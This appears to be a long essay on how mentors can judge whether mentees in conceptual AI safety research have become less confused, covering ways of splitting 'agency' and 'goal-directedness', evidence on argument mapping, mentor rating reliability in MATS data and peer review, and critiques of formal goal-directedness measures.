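An empty row, meaning a combination of answers with no example, doesn't always show that the subquestions were badly split. Force, mass and acceleration can't all vary independently, because any two determine the third, but separating them still greatly clarified physics. The mentee has to say whether a row is empty because the definitions rule it out or because nothing in the world fits it, since in the second case they may have discovered something.

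### Two published splits

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, proposed six traits of agency in a 2020 series of essays on the risks of advanced AI. Roughly, a system is more of an agent the more it has of these:

- *self-awareness*: it understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world;
- *planning*: it considers many possible courses of action, including long ones;
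- *consequentialism*: it chooses among those plans by the value of their outcomes;
- *scale*: its choices are sensitive to effects that are distant in space or time;
- *coherence*: it is internally unified in carrying out the plan it judges best;
- *flexibility*: it adapts its plans when circumstances change.

Ngo says a system should count as goal-directed if it scores highly on most of the traits on the list, so lacking one doesn't rule it out. The most useful separation is between scale and the other traits. Ngo wanted to be able to describe a highly capable agent without large-scale goals, a possibility missing from many arguments about AI danger. For example, someone who wants a coffee could order ten to make sure at least one arrives. Most people never consider this, but not because they are bad at planning.

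The traits do less well on independence. One reader asked whether a system needs the first two to have consequentialism. Under Ngo's wording, it certainly needs planning, because consequentialism is a way of choosing among plans. Ngo and a reader also disagreed about scale. The reader imagined two systems trying to prove the same mathematical conjecture, one by thinking about it and the other by first turning the galaxy into a computer. The reader attributed the difference to how much agency each system has, while Ngo attributed it to their goals. Ngo conceded that "large-scale" may be a bad name, since the trait also depends on how a system thinks about its goal. They agree on what the two systems would do, so at least part of the disagreement seems to be about words.

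The other split, between behaviour and inner structure, caused a longer argument. Shimi had claimed in a post that goal-directedness is a property of behaviour alone. Shimi reasoned that we care about goal-directedness because we want to predict whether systems will be safe and useful, which depends only on what they do. Two systems that would act identically in every possible situation should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one is a giant lookup table. On this view, looking inside a system is just the practical way to predict its behaviour.

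One commenter compared goal-directedness to anger, which is easier to understand as a state of mind than as a pattern of punching. Another objected that although goals may be among the *causes* of dangerous behaviour, it doesn't follow that they have to be defined by it. Similarly, a doctor might care about an infection only because of its symptoms without thinking that the infection is the symptoms.

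The first commenter then proposed banning the word "definition". Shimi soon used it again, but the attempt revealed that they had meant different things by "internal structure". Shimi meant source code or the physical state of a brain. The commenter meant a more abstract description, for example that the Go program AlphaGo searches through possible games. Without the search, the remaining network still plays well. An observer would struggle to tell the two versions apart by watching them play, but knowing which one searches helps predict their moves in new positions.

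"Behaviour" was ambiguous as well. Shimi meant everything a system would ever do, while the AlphaGo example is about what someone has observed so far. Both can be right, since full behaviour might settle the matter even though observed behaviour doesn't. About a year later, in *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi called the original post confused and argued more modestly that researchers need to better understand the range of behaviours that goal-directed systems show, and will probably need to look inside systems to check for it. Shimi says the remaining crux is whether anyone can formalise that range, which is a much more useful question to disagree about than the original one.

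A mentee took up the same split in *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness*, written at MIRI under Evan Hubinger's guidance. The post begins with a case where the two answers differ. A finite automaton is a simple machine that reads symbols and moves between states. A deterministic one always has exactly one next state, while a nondeterministic one may have several. Any nondeterministic machine has a deterministic equivalent, though often a far larger one (up to 1,024 states for an original with 10). A deterministic machine that emulates a nondeterministic one therefore counts as nondeterministic by its behaviour but deterministic by its mechanism.

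The post then conjectures that, under certain assumptions, systems that behave in a goal-directed way will also have an explicit goal inside them and a process that pursues it. If so, one combination in the table above never occurs under those assumptions, although the definitions allow it. The post also warns that its chart groups subquestions by theme and isn't a complete breakdown. This makes it a very good example of the marker. Shimi's reply still found a weak point, doubting that anyone could build a nondeterministic mechanism. If no one can, the analogy covers fewer combinations than it seems to.

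Neither side of this split determines *which* goal a system has. Rajcic and Søgaard discuss work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to recognise goal-directedness from a model's internal activity. To identify the goal, such a classifier would have to distinguish the goal of winning a tennis match from the goal of winning it within an hour, which is the same difficulty someone watching the mouse faces.

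### When splitting goes wrong

In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski lists some established subproblems of AI safety, including how to give a system the right values and how to stop it gaming its reward. No specific plan connects them, so someone who solves one can't be confident the solution will be useful. Stating the subproblems carefully enough would prevent this, but Demski thinks people are still too confused about the key concepts to do so. He recommends working on the whole problem for a while before choosing a part.

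A commenter on the post goes further and says that nobody has divided alignment into even two fully separable subproblems in a way that has lasted. By "separable" the commenter means that someone could work on one and almost ignore the other, as people do throughout the economy. This is a stricter standard than the one in the table of cases. Whether a system represents its result and whether it corrects for disturbance are different questions, but a researcher may well need a theory of one to make progress on the other, as we should expect if Wentworth is right about the cluster.

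A mentee can also use subquestions to put off the main question. Asked whether the grid-walking model wants the key, they might return with 14 sensible subquestions about wanting, representation, persistence and consciousness, but no view on any of them. Chalmers's condition for one dispute being part of another is a good way to shorten the list. The mentor asks whether settling each subquestion would change what the mentee thinks about the model and the key. The mentee crosses out those that wouldn't and starts with the one that would change their view the most. A mentee who can't cross out any probably doesn't yet know what they were asking.

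### Evidence from argument mapping

The closest thing to training in this skill is argument mapping. In a typical exercise, students diagram the argument in a short text, drawing its claims as boxes and the support between them as arrows. Van Gelder (2015) says in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills* that even philosophers can find it surprisingly hard to work out which claims support which.

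Van Gelder pooled 26 studies of one-semester courses that tested students' critical thinking before and after. The average gain was about 0.7 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of starting scores to about the 76th. In the 15 studies where argument mapping was the main activity and students practised a lot, the average gain was 0.85. A semester at college produces a gain of about 0.11 by itself, and van Gelder cites 0.34 for critical thinking courses in general.

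When van Gelder wrote, no randomised trial had compared mapping with another way of teaching, and many of the 26 studies were unpublished. The comparison with 0.34 also slightly favours mapping. Clearing House Unterricht's *Critical Thinking as an Instructional Goal* (2023) summarises a later meta-analysis by Abrami and colleagues, in which the average effect of teaching critical thinking depended on study design.

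| Design | Average effect | Results pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after, no control group | 0.39 | 363 |
| Control group without random assignment | 0.33 | 361 |
| Randomised experiment | 0.30 | 128 |

Mapping's 0.7 comes from designs like those in the top row, so the fairer comparison is with 0.39. Mapping's figure is still much higher, though keen teachers and long hours of practice may explain some of the difference.

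A less encouraging 2014 meta-analysis by Wecker and Fischer, reported by Clearing House Unterricht, looked at computer programs that help students argue with one another. Across 1,235 school and university students, the programs improved argumentation skills by 0.39 standard deviations but had no effect on how much students learned about the subject. Dividing up "agent" is also harder than mapping a text, because the mentee has to find parts that no author has laid out. A mentee who writes tidier subquestions after such a course may not understand agency any better, just as one who raises more objections after a month of Builder/Breaker may not.

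## How far mentors agree and what their judgements predict

Two mentors read a mentee's list of subquestions about the grid-walking model. One thinks the mentee has understood the problem, and the other thinks the mentee has only learned to write lists of subquestions. At least one of them must be wrong, and they could have agreed and still been wrong.

*Reliability* is how far repeated or independent judgements of the same person agree. *Validity* is how well a judgement measures what it should measure, which here is improvement in the mentee's concepts. Reliable judgements aren't always valid, since mentors who all favour a certain vocabulary would agree with one another but learn little about who understands agency. Poor reliability still limits validity, because judgements that keep contradicting one another can't be very accurate.

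No published study has tested whether two mentors in agency research agree when they independently record the four markers in the same mentees, or whether the markers predict which mentees later do better conceptual work. The closest studies examine expert judgements of other things, such as a newcomer's general promise, a research proposal or a doctor's skill.

### What mentors say they value

In interviews, seven current or former MATS mentors described who had stood out in the summer and autumn 2022 cohorts and what the others lacked. They valued persistence. Their most promising participants stayed curious and energetic when they had no clear direction, or when their first one or two had failed. The mentors also valued resourcefulness. When stuck, resourceful participants read around the problem, wrote to researchers and asked other participants for help, while many others lost a lot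 of time trying to work everything out alone.

The quality closest to the four markers was having "strong and concrete models" of AI safety. Someone with a concrete model can presumably give examples from it and say where it would fail, though this is a guess. To acquire such models, some mentors recommended talking to researchers who already have them, while others recommended thinking about the problem alone for a long time.

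Mentors also wanted participants to explain briefly what they had done and where they were stuck, because meetings were short. A clearly stated question saves time whether or not the person asking it has become less confused, so mentors may reward the first marker partly because it is convenient.

The interviewer had studied clinical psychology and wondered whether this had steered the conversations towards motivation and mental health, but these topics came up even after very open questions. Politeness may also have affected the answers, since it is more comfortable to say that the best participants were persistent than that they were cleverer. The interviewer listened for tactful substitutes such as "better judgement" and rarely heard them. There were only seven mentors, and some supervised work on language models, so the interviews can't show what mentors of conceptual work value most.

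MATS's stated aims come closer to the markers. In *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues define research "taste" as good judgement about direction, including which subquestions to investigate and which assumptions to test. According to *predicting alignment award winners using chatgpt 4*, judges of two essay contests on AI alignment scored each entry on understanding of the problem, likely progress (counted double) and understanding of the solution's limitations. The limitations score resembles the third marker, but it makes up only a quarter of the total, so two judges could give an entry the same total but very different limitations scores.

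### What MATS ratings measure

At the end of the winter 2023–24 programme, mentors evaluated 56 participants. They rated how strongly they believed each should receive support to continue, and the average was 8.1 out of 10. They thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference and 16% could found a new research organisation. The mentors had chosen the participants themselves and worked with them for months, which probably made these forecasts generous.

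Much more data is now available from MATS (2026), an analysis with no named author that covers applications and mentor ratings from several later cohorts. Mentors rated participants on skill in their field, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. In MATS's *C4 — Has selection quality improved across cohorts?*, cohort averages range from 7.16 to 7.52 out of 10, and the share of participants averaging at least 8 ranges from 22% to 40%. It is hard to say what an 8 means, because one mentor said they gave 7s and 8s to people they were excited about and felt bad about going higher unless it was obviously justified, while another might give an 8 to anyone competent.

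None of the four ratings is about conceptual clarity, and mentors hardly distinguish between them. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* looked for the weighted sum of the ratings that captures the most variation between participants. A sum that weights all four about equally captured between 60% and 69% of the variation, depending on the cohort. If the ratings were unrelated, the best sum would capture about a quarter. Correlations between 0.47 and 0.59 for every pair of ratings would produce roughly the observed range.

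MATS calls this a halo effect, meaning that a good overall impression raises every specific rating. Participants who know their field may also carry out research better, and the ratings alone can't distinguish these explanations. If different mentors rated different qualities, the halo effect would shrink, but any real connection between the qualities would remain. Someone using the four markers faces the same problem, because a mentor who was impressed by a mentee's clear question on Monday may give too much credit for a mediocre counterexample on Thursday.

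MATS also has reviewers grade the research plan that each participant writes, but a mentor's rating of a participant tells us very little about how a reviewer will grade the plan. MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* reports correlations between the grades and the ratings of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 for three successive cohorts. The grades also had almost no relation to whether participants later published anything, with correlations from −0.03 to 0.08, though participants in the latest cohort had had only about six months to publish. The low correlations don't show that either group judged badly, because a plan and a person are different things to judge and the rubric changed between cohorts.

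According to MATS's *C1 — Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?*, a randomly chosen successful applicant had a higher coding test score than a randomly chosen unsuccessful one about 70% to 78% of the time. Among those admitted, however, the correlation between test score and mentor rating was between −0.18 and 0.02. MATS concludes that the test doesn't predict performance, but this may be too quick, because only admitted applicants have mentor ratings. Those admitted with poor coding scores presumably had other strengths, which could hide a real benefit of coding skill. A mentor who accepts only mentees who ask clear questions will have the same problem, since clear questions may seem to predict nothing within that group.

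Mentor ratings are also hard to predict from applications. MATS reports that all the application data together accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. These figures are probably too high because each calculation included fewer than 70 people.

Earlier impressions aren't much better predictors. Lawrence Chan, in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, recalls that a workshop organiser in 2015 thought Chan was probably not good enough at mathematics to contribute to AI safety. Chan later worked at several AI safety organisations and co-wrote more than five papers in one year. Chan adds that taste is especially hard to judge in newcomers, because almost everyone starts with poorly thought-out ideas and improves with practice. These stories come from people who succeeded, and those whom the organisers judged correctly are less likely to write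 about it.

A senior researcher made a less selective check by looking back at 60 junior AI safety researchers and comparing early ratings of their promise with later ones. On a ten-point scale, the average rating changed by only 0.05, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.37. If the changes were normally distributed, nearly half of the ratings moved by a point or more. The two strongest performers were initially rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". Some of these changes could reflect real improvement, so the early ratings may have been accurate at the time.

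### How often experts agree

The closest measurement of agreement in AI safety comes from *TASTE*, in which Baig, Joren and Benton built a test of whether AI models can judge research proposals. They recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field to score 135 proposals for experiments. Four researchers scored each set of three proposals alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then checked how often the two researchers in the other pair shared each researcher's preferences between proposals, which would happen 50% of the time by chance.

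| Researcher's stated confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as they would have by chance. Discussion seems to have helped only when a researcher felt strongly confident afterwards, which was the case in 65 of the 353 comparisons, but with samples this small, the rise from 59% to 68% could be due to chance. Agreement was higher when the researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale, reaching 79% over 147 comparisons of proposals that addressed different prompts.

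This is discouraging for mentors who hope to detect a mentee's progress. Experts can often agree that one proposal is much better than another, but the change in a mentee's thinking over three months may be closer in size to the small differences these researchers disagreed about. Mentors may find it easier to agree on whether a counterexample fits a definition, though, since they don't have to guess which experiment will turn out to be worth doing.

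Journals have measured agreement for much longer. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Some of the studies reported *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 0 means the judges agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. The average was 0.17 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.21). If two reviewers each accept half of all manuscripts, they will agree on 50% by chance, but a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on about 58%. By the same formula, the 68% in the table corresponds to a kappa of about 0.36 and the initial 53% to about 0.06.

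Other studies reported an *intraclass correlation*, which is roughly the share of variation in ratings that comes from differences between manuscripts rather than between reviewers. The average was 0.34 (95% interval 0.29 to 0.39), or 0.23 under a method that gives large studies more weight. Larger studies found less agreement, and Bornmann and colleagues consider studies reporting high agreement less credible, so 0.34 may be too high.

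### Adding more judges

A mentor who wants a more reliable verdict can ask colleagues for theirs. The Spearman-Brown formula predicts how much this will help. If a single judge has reliability r, the average of k judges has reliability

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r).

With the peer reviewers' figure of 0.34 and three judges, this gives

r₃ = (3 × 0.34) / (1 + 2 × 0.34) = 1.02 / 1.68 ≈ 0.61.

With the lower single-judge reliability of 0.23, averaging three judges' ratings raises reliability to only about 0.47. With 0.34, reaching 0.80, a common target for important decisions about individuals, requires eight judges, and few mentees have that many mentors.

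Reliability also limits validity. In classical test theory, the correlation between a rating and what it should measure can't exceed the square root of the rating's reliability. The limit is about 0.58 for one judge with a reliability of 0.34, and about 0.78 for the average of three such judges. The real correlation could still be zero if the judges agree about the wrong thing.

The formula assumes that the judges are equally good and that their errors are unrelated. Mentors in a small field may make related errors, because they have often read the same posts, admire the same people and discuss their mentees with each other. If all three mistake fluency for insight, averaging their verdicts makes the mistake more consistent. They can avoid at least some shared errors by writing down their verdicts before they talk.

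Averaging also assumes that the judges are answering the same question. In MATS's *D2 — How consistent are streams with the central composite?*, 25 research groups ranked applicants whom the programme had already scored centrally. The correlation between a group's ranking and the central score ranged from −0.60 to 0.88. Most groups ranked ten people or fewer, so chance alone would produce a wide range, but some groups probably wanted different skills. Similarly, one mentor may call a mentee less confused because the mentee can now define goal-directedness, while a second mentor calls the same mentee confused because the definition doesn't help with the second mentor's project. Averaging their scores would hide what they disagree about.

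### Checklists and paired comparisons

Mentors could probably agree more if they turned the four markers into a checklist and recorded, for example, whether the mentee listed the possible answers, gave a near miss, and raised an objection before anyone asked for one. But the checklist might not measure what they care about.

Medical schools use the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), in which candidates move between stations and handle a case at each one. An examiner scores them by ticking off actions on a checklist or by giving an overall rating. In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999) reported the finding stated in the title, which gave medical educators a reason to distrust checklists. A plausible explanation is that experienced doctors skip questions whose answers they can already infer, and so lose the points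 for asking them. An expert on agency might likewise go straight to the example of a river that flows round a fallen tree, without first listing the possible answers or dividing up the question.

Later evidence is more favorable to checklists. Examiners scored internal medicine residents in their first to fourth years at 27 stations, using both checklists and overall ratings. The overall ratings rose with training while the checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. A review of 45 studies that compared the methods found stronger evidence for checklists than critics had supposed. But the residents were all still training, so a checklist might track their progress well and still undervalue an experienced doctor's shortcuts. A mentor could reasonably use a checklist with beginners and rely on it less as they improve.

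Another method does without a list of criteria. Bisson, Gilmore and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring conceptual understanding using comparative judgement*, proposed having experts compare students' answers to a mathematics question. An expert sees two answers at a time and decides which shows better understanding, and different experts see many different pairs. A statistical model then finds the scores that best explain the decisions. In a common version, if answers A and B have scores a and b, the probability that an expert prefers A is

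eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ),

so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The method suits concepts like "goal", where experts may recognise a good explanation without being able to write a marking scheme for it. Assessors can also write a question on a new topic quickly, because they don't need a detailed rubric.

*Measuring conceptual understanding* (Jones, Inglis and colleagues, 2013) reports an earlier trial in which eight mathematics education experts compared 25 students' answers about fractions, and their decisions were highly consistent. Consistent judgements are easier to reach about fractions because the experts agree on what a fraction is. Two mentors who disagree about whether a marble rolling downhill has a goal may well prefer different explanations of the marble.

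The method also doesn't show what the experts are responding to. Jones, Bisson and colleagues (2019) argue in *Measuring conceptual understanding in randomised controlled trials* that many tests meant to measure deep understanding measure only surface procedures, and they suggest comparative judgement as a possible remedy. But experts who compare two explanations may consistently choose the better-written one, and fluent delivery can sway judges under any scoring method. For a mentor, the method's main advantage is that it can compare a mentee with their earlier self. Colleagues could read the mentee's explanations from March and June, with the dates removed, and say which is better.

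### From a marker to a probability

How much a marker should raise a mentor's confidence that a mentee has the insight depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times as often the marker appears in people who have the insight as in people who lack it. Nobody has measured this ratio for the four markers, so the numbers below are illustrative.

Imagine 100 mentees, 30 of whom understand why "maximises a utility function" excludes nothing. Suppose that, when asked, 80% of those who understand give a good counterexample, as do 40% of those who don't, perhaps because they remember one. Then 24 mentees who understand and 28 who don't give a good counterexample. The likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, so a good counterexample raises the probability that a mentee understands from 30% to 24/52, or about 46%. A mentor who declares the mentee less confused on this evidence is still more likely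 to be wrong than right.

A missing marker is also informative. Only six of the 48 mentees who fail to produce a counterexample have the insight, so the probability that such a mentee has it falls to 12.5%. With these numbers, the marker is better for identifying mentees who probably don't understand than for confirming that a mentee does.

This assumes that the mentor can tell a good counterexample from a bad one. If the mentor gets this wrong 20% of the time in each direction, they will credit a good counterexample to 68% of mentees who have the insight and 44% of those who do not. The probability that a mentee credited with a good counterexample has the insight is then about 40% instead of 46%, so the marker loses a good part of its value as evidence.

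Suppose the mentee also anticipates a serious objection, a second marker with the same rates. If the two markers are independent both among people who have the insight and among people who lack it, about 19 of the 24 mentees with the insight will show both, as will about 11 of the 28 without it. The probability that a mentee who shows both has the insight rises to about 63%. With four such markers in total, it would be about 87%.

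If the second marker only repeats the first, the probability stays at 46%. This happens when the "objection" is the counterexample in other words, or when the mentor has already made up their mind. Partial overlap between the markers is more likely. A talkative, well-read mentee who lacks the insight but has managed the counterexample may well manage the objection too. If 70% of such mentees do, instead of 40%, seeing both markers raises the probability only to about 49%.

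MATS's *D1 — Does signal-agreement predict ranking better than any single signal?* combined weak signals by counting how many of five measures put an applicant above the median. Research groups ranked 9% of applicants who were above the median on none of the measures and 67% of those who were above it on all five. However, only 24 applicants were above it on all five, and this required taking an optional test that stronger applicants were more likely to take. The count also separated ranked from unranked applicants no better than the best single measure, a composite score.

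The optional test asked applicants to evaluate a hypothetical research direction. According to the figures in MATS's *A5 — Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?*, 26 of the 103 test-takers whom a research group ranked had reached the top grade (25%), compared with 29 of the 290 whom no group ranked (10%). This gives a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The ratio describes how well the test predicts which applicants selectors choose, rather than their insight, and the grade itself may have influenced the selectors.

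Coaching weakens a marker even if it harms no one's understanding. If a month of practice raised the share of the 100 imaginary mentees without the insight who can produce a good counterexample from 40% to 70%, 24 mentees with the insight and 49 without it would show the marker. The probability of insight after seeing the marker would then be 24/73, or about 33%, which is barely higher than the mentor's starting estimate of 30%. Failing to show the marker would also be less informative, since the probability of insight after a failure would be 22% instead of 12.5%.

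AI tools can have the same effect without the month of practice. MATS flagged 24 of the people who took its research-taste test for misusing AI. They scored 64.2 on average, compared with 64.4 for honest applicants in the top grade.

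## When clear-sounding work hides confusion

Work can show most of the four markers and still rest on a confusion. Adam Shimi's 2021 attempt to measure goal-directedness is a useful example because Shimi knew the subject well, asked for criticism, and later explained publicly what had gone wrong.

### Shimi's formulas

Shimi imagined knowing everything a system would do in every environment, and asked which facts in this enormous record bear on its goals. A goal was a set of states to reach in each environment, such as the squares with cheese on them. For each goal, Shimi defined these numbers:

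- *complexity*: the length of the shortest program that picks out the goal;
- *generalisation*: how often the system reaches the goal, with a deduction for goals that random moves would soon reach anyway;
- *efficiency*: how many steps the best possible system would need, divided by how many this one takes;
- *explainability*: how closely the system's moves match those favoured by a system trained to pursue the goal.

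A further number recorded how well a simple mechanical model predicts the system, so that readers could compare the two explanations.

A mentor using the markers would have been impressed. Shimi had split "Is it goal-directed?" into several questions and ruled out goals as complicated as the system itself, which blocks the crudest versions of Shah's construction. Shimi had also found a counterexample to one of the scores. If a system chooses among angles, a prediction that is 5 degrees off is nearly right, but it counted as completely wrong under the score for the simple model.

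Shimi first called the result a definition and, in a revision, a set of "sufficient statistics". A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data relevant to a question. For someone estimating a coin's bias from 100 tosses, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses adds no information about the bias. Wentworth objected that Shimi had shown at most that the numbers were relevant. To call them sufficient, Shimi had to argue that nothing else about the system could matter, and the post didn't attempt this.

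Wentworth then picked out the formula behind explainability. At each step, it subtracts the value of the system's move from the value of the best move, then divides by the value of the best move. The average over all steps is the system's deviation from the goal. For example, if a mouse at a junction makes a move worth 2 when the best move was worth 4, the result for that step is 0.5.

| How the values are written | Best move | Mouse's move | Deviation |
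|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Every value doubled | 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 96 added to every value | 100 | 98 | 0.02 |

All three rows describe the same mouse with the same preferences, since doubling every value or adding a constant changes neither the order of the moves nor the relative sizes of the gaps between them. Yet in the last row the goal seems to explain the mouse's behaviour almost perfectly. Wentworth argued more broadly that nobody had given a reason to choose this formula over many others that looked just as plausible. If plausible formulas disagree, at least one is wrong, and the person choosing between them doesn't yet understand the concept well enough to measure more than a proxy for it. Someone rewarded for a low deviation could get one by adding a huge constant.

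Shimi conceded that the numbers weren't literally sufficient, but thought making the claim was still useful because it gave other people something definite to test. After a private conversation, Shimi agreed with Wentworth more fully. The arguments about goal-directedness are like a set of equations, and the right formalisation is whatever solves them. If they have many solutions, it is misleading to present one as *the* solution. Shimi then tried to find arguments that would leave only one solution.

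The first defence still has some merit. Wentworth could expose the flaw with one line of algebra because Shimi had written a formula. A paragraph about how well goals "explain" behaviour might have gone unchallenged for years. But the formula also made the work look further along than it was.

### Forced and unforced choices

Wentworth developed the objection in *What's So Bad About Ad-Hoc Mathematical Definitions?*, posted under the username johnswentworth, which opens with an early attempt to measure information. Someone wants to know how much a noisy reading tells them about an engine's temperature, and the statistician Karl Pearson suggests the square of the correlation coefficient. This measure has some sensible properties but fails in simple cases. Suppose the engine is equally likely to be 10 degrees too cold, exactly right or 10 degrees too hot, and a warning light comes on whenever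 the temperature is wrong. The light is informative, since when it is off the driver knows the temperature exactly, but its correlation with the temperature is zero because "too hot" and "too cold" cancel out.

Claude Shannon's later measure, mutual information, gives the light about 0.92 bits, which is much more sensible. But it doesn't suit every purpose. An encrypted message may determine the original completely, and so contain all the information by Shannon's measure, even though an eavesdropper would need centuries to extract any. The right measure depends partly on what someone wants to do with the information.

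A mentee who can give a reason for each part of a definition, including the parts that look arbitrary, has understood much more than one who can only say what the parts are. For example, statisticians usually measure spread by variance, the average *squared* distance from the mean, and students often ask why they don't use the plain distance. One reason for squaring is to make the spreads of independent quantities add up. Suppose a coin toss wins or loses one pound. Both measures give a spread of 1. Two independent tosses give a total of −2, 0, 0 or 2 with equal probability, so the variance is 2, the sum of the separate variances, but the average plain distance is still 1.

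Precision alone is easy to achieve. *Definitions Definitions Do We Need Them* (2010) gives the example of a "special prime", a prime *p* for which *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are also prime. The definition is exact, but only 3 satisfies it, because one of *p*, *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 is always divisible by 3. A mentee could prove several theorems about special primes before noticing that 3 is the only one.

A mentee can also repair a definition without understanding what was wrong with it. According to *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, a solution is ad hoc if no explanation backs it or if it doesn't diagnose the problem. Suppose a mentee deals with the mouse that always turns left and leaves prints in the flour by adding "and footprints don't count" to the definition. The definition now handles that mouse correctly, but it doesn't cover the next side effect, which might be a squeak. A mentee has diagnosed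 the problem if they say that it comes from outcomes that merely record the mouse's moves, even if they can't yet say in general which outcomes do so.

### Whether an understood concept should be easy to formalise

Shimi, who had a doctorate in theoretical computer science, later wrote about being drawn to formal definitions because mathematics looked more like real research than talking did. Shimi described rushing to produce a formula, studying the formula itself, and forgetting to check whether it captured the intended idea. The relief of having something exact to work on makes that check easy to skip.

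Shimi's remedies include distrusting any feeling of certainty about a formula. Another is to imagine that the formula has failed and look for where, for example by searching for cases in which a goal and its opposite get nearly the same score. A third is to build several simple models that contradict each other, so that it's obvious nobody can just pick one. Wentworth advised formalising a concept for one application at a time, but said this works only if people then try other applications and unify the results. Wentworth doesn't generally expect a good account from fewer than three applications. Shimi also warned that the advice could harm people trained in philosophy or most social sciences, who may need to build more mathematical models.

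One commenter argued the opposite, that anyone who has really cleared up a concept should need little further effort to formalise it, so failing to do so is a warning that they are still confused. The commenter cited Yudkowsky's test of whether someone understands a property well enough to write a program that has it. The program might do nothing useful, but trying to write it would show whether the person understood the property as well as they thought.

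Shimi replied that people had made progress on ideas such as deception without formalising them, and that a concept only has to be clear enough for its application. By the end, Shimi accepted that a *completely* clarified concept should have a mathematical model, and the commenter accepted that people can make progress before they have one. They still differed in emphasis, since the commenter expects good research to produce many premature formulas along the way, as checks.

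A mentee's failed attempt to formalise an idea may be more informative to a mentor than a successful one. A mentee who tries to write down "the system corrects for disturbance" and realises they can't say which disturbances count has found a gap in the concept. One who succeeds may have filled the gap with whatever made the algebra work. Asking a mentee to formalise an idea is therefore a good way to find confusion, but a formula is weak evidence that the confusion has gone.

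Philosophers have discussed the same problem since the first half of the twentieth century. Rudolf Carnap used *explication* to mean replacing an inexact concept with a more exact one. He wanted the replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and simple. Dutilh Novaes and Reck (2015), in *Carnapian explication, formalisms as cognitive tools, and the paradox of adequate formalization*, argue that similarity and fruitfulness conflict. A replacement that agrees with the old concept everywhere will probably teach people little, while one that departs from it may be about something else. They call this the paradox of adequate formalisation, and think formalisation is still worth doing because it helps people discover things.

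They also argue that exactness matters less than Carnap's writing suggests. It comes in degrees, and its value depends on what it helps people do. Explication can proceed in stages. For example, Greek habits of debate led to Aristotle's rules for a game of questions and answers, then to a definition of deductive argument, and then to a formal system of syllogisms. A mentee whose definition of "goal" is only somewhat more exact than last month's may still be making worthwhile progress.

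This complicates Wentworth's criticism a little. If a good replacement may depart from intuition, a formula can give a surprising verdict without being a mere proxy. A definition on which thermostats have no goals could be worth adopting if it helped predict which systems will work around obstacles, even though some people feel that thermostats want something. But in Shimi's formula, adding 96 to every value changes the verdict without changing anything about the mouse, and this departure from intuition has no such benefit.

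Before building a formal account of truth, Alfred Tarski stated informally but precisely what any such account must get right. A mentee could do the same with their own topic, which would make it harder to adjust the conditions later to suit a formula they have become fond of.

### Measures that came later

MacDermott and colleagues state three conditions for a measure of goal-directedness and prove that theirs meets them. The first, which Shimi's formula failed, is that the measure must stay the same when the utilities are multiplied by any nonzero number or a constant is added to them.

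An older method turns utilities into predictions by making the probability of each move proportional to *e* raised to its utility. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, the method predicts that the mouse will go towards the cheese 88% of the time. With 2 and −2, which express the same preferences, it predicts 98%. A mouse that always goes to the cheese fits the second prediction better, so it would seem more goal-directed just because someone had written larger numbers. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by comparing the mouse with hypothetical agents of every level of skill and keeping the best match. Doubling the utilities then has no effect, because a less skilled agent with the larger numbers makes the same predictions as a more skilled one with the smaller numbers.

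Their other conditions are that the score is lowest for random moves and highest for uniquely best (or uniquely worst) ones, and that a system scores zero for anything it can't affect. These conditions still don't determine the formula. Squaring their score and dividing by the highest possible score produces a measure that also meets all three conditions, but it gives a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time about 0.05 instead of 0.19. The better argument for the original score is that it has a clear meaning. It measures how much evidence the behaviour provides that the system is pursuing the goal rather than moving at random.

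That meaning is narrower than the name "goal-directedness" suggests. A mouse that makes one perfect turn scores 0.69, and a mouse that makes ten scores 6.9. The second mouse scores higher because it has given the observer ten times as much evidence, not because it wants the cheese ten times as much.

One of the experiments by MacDermott and colleagues shows how the score's name could mislead. They used a small grid with a cliff along one edge, where wind sometimes pushes the agent off course. They enlarged the target from one square to as many as four and calculated the best behaviour each time. The score for reaching the target fell as the target grew, although the agent was always doing as well as possible. As they explain, doing well had become easier, so it was weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. They also warn that low evidence doesn't mean a lack of goal-directedness, and that two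 nearly identical systems can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the grid. A mentee who quotes only the score and its name will miss all this, and the mentor may too.

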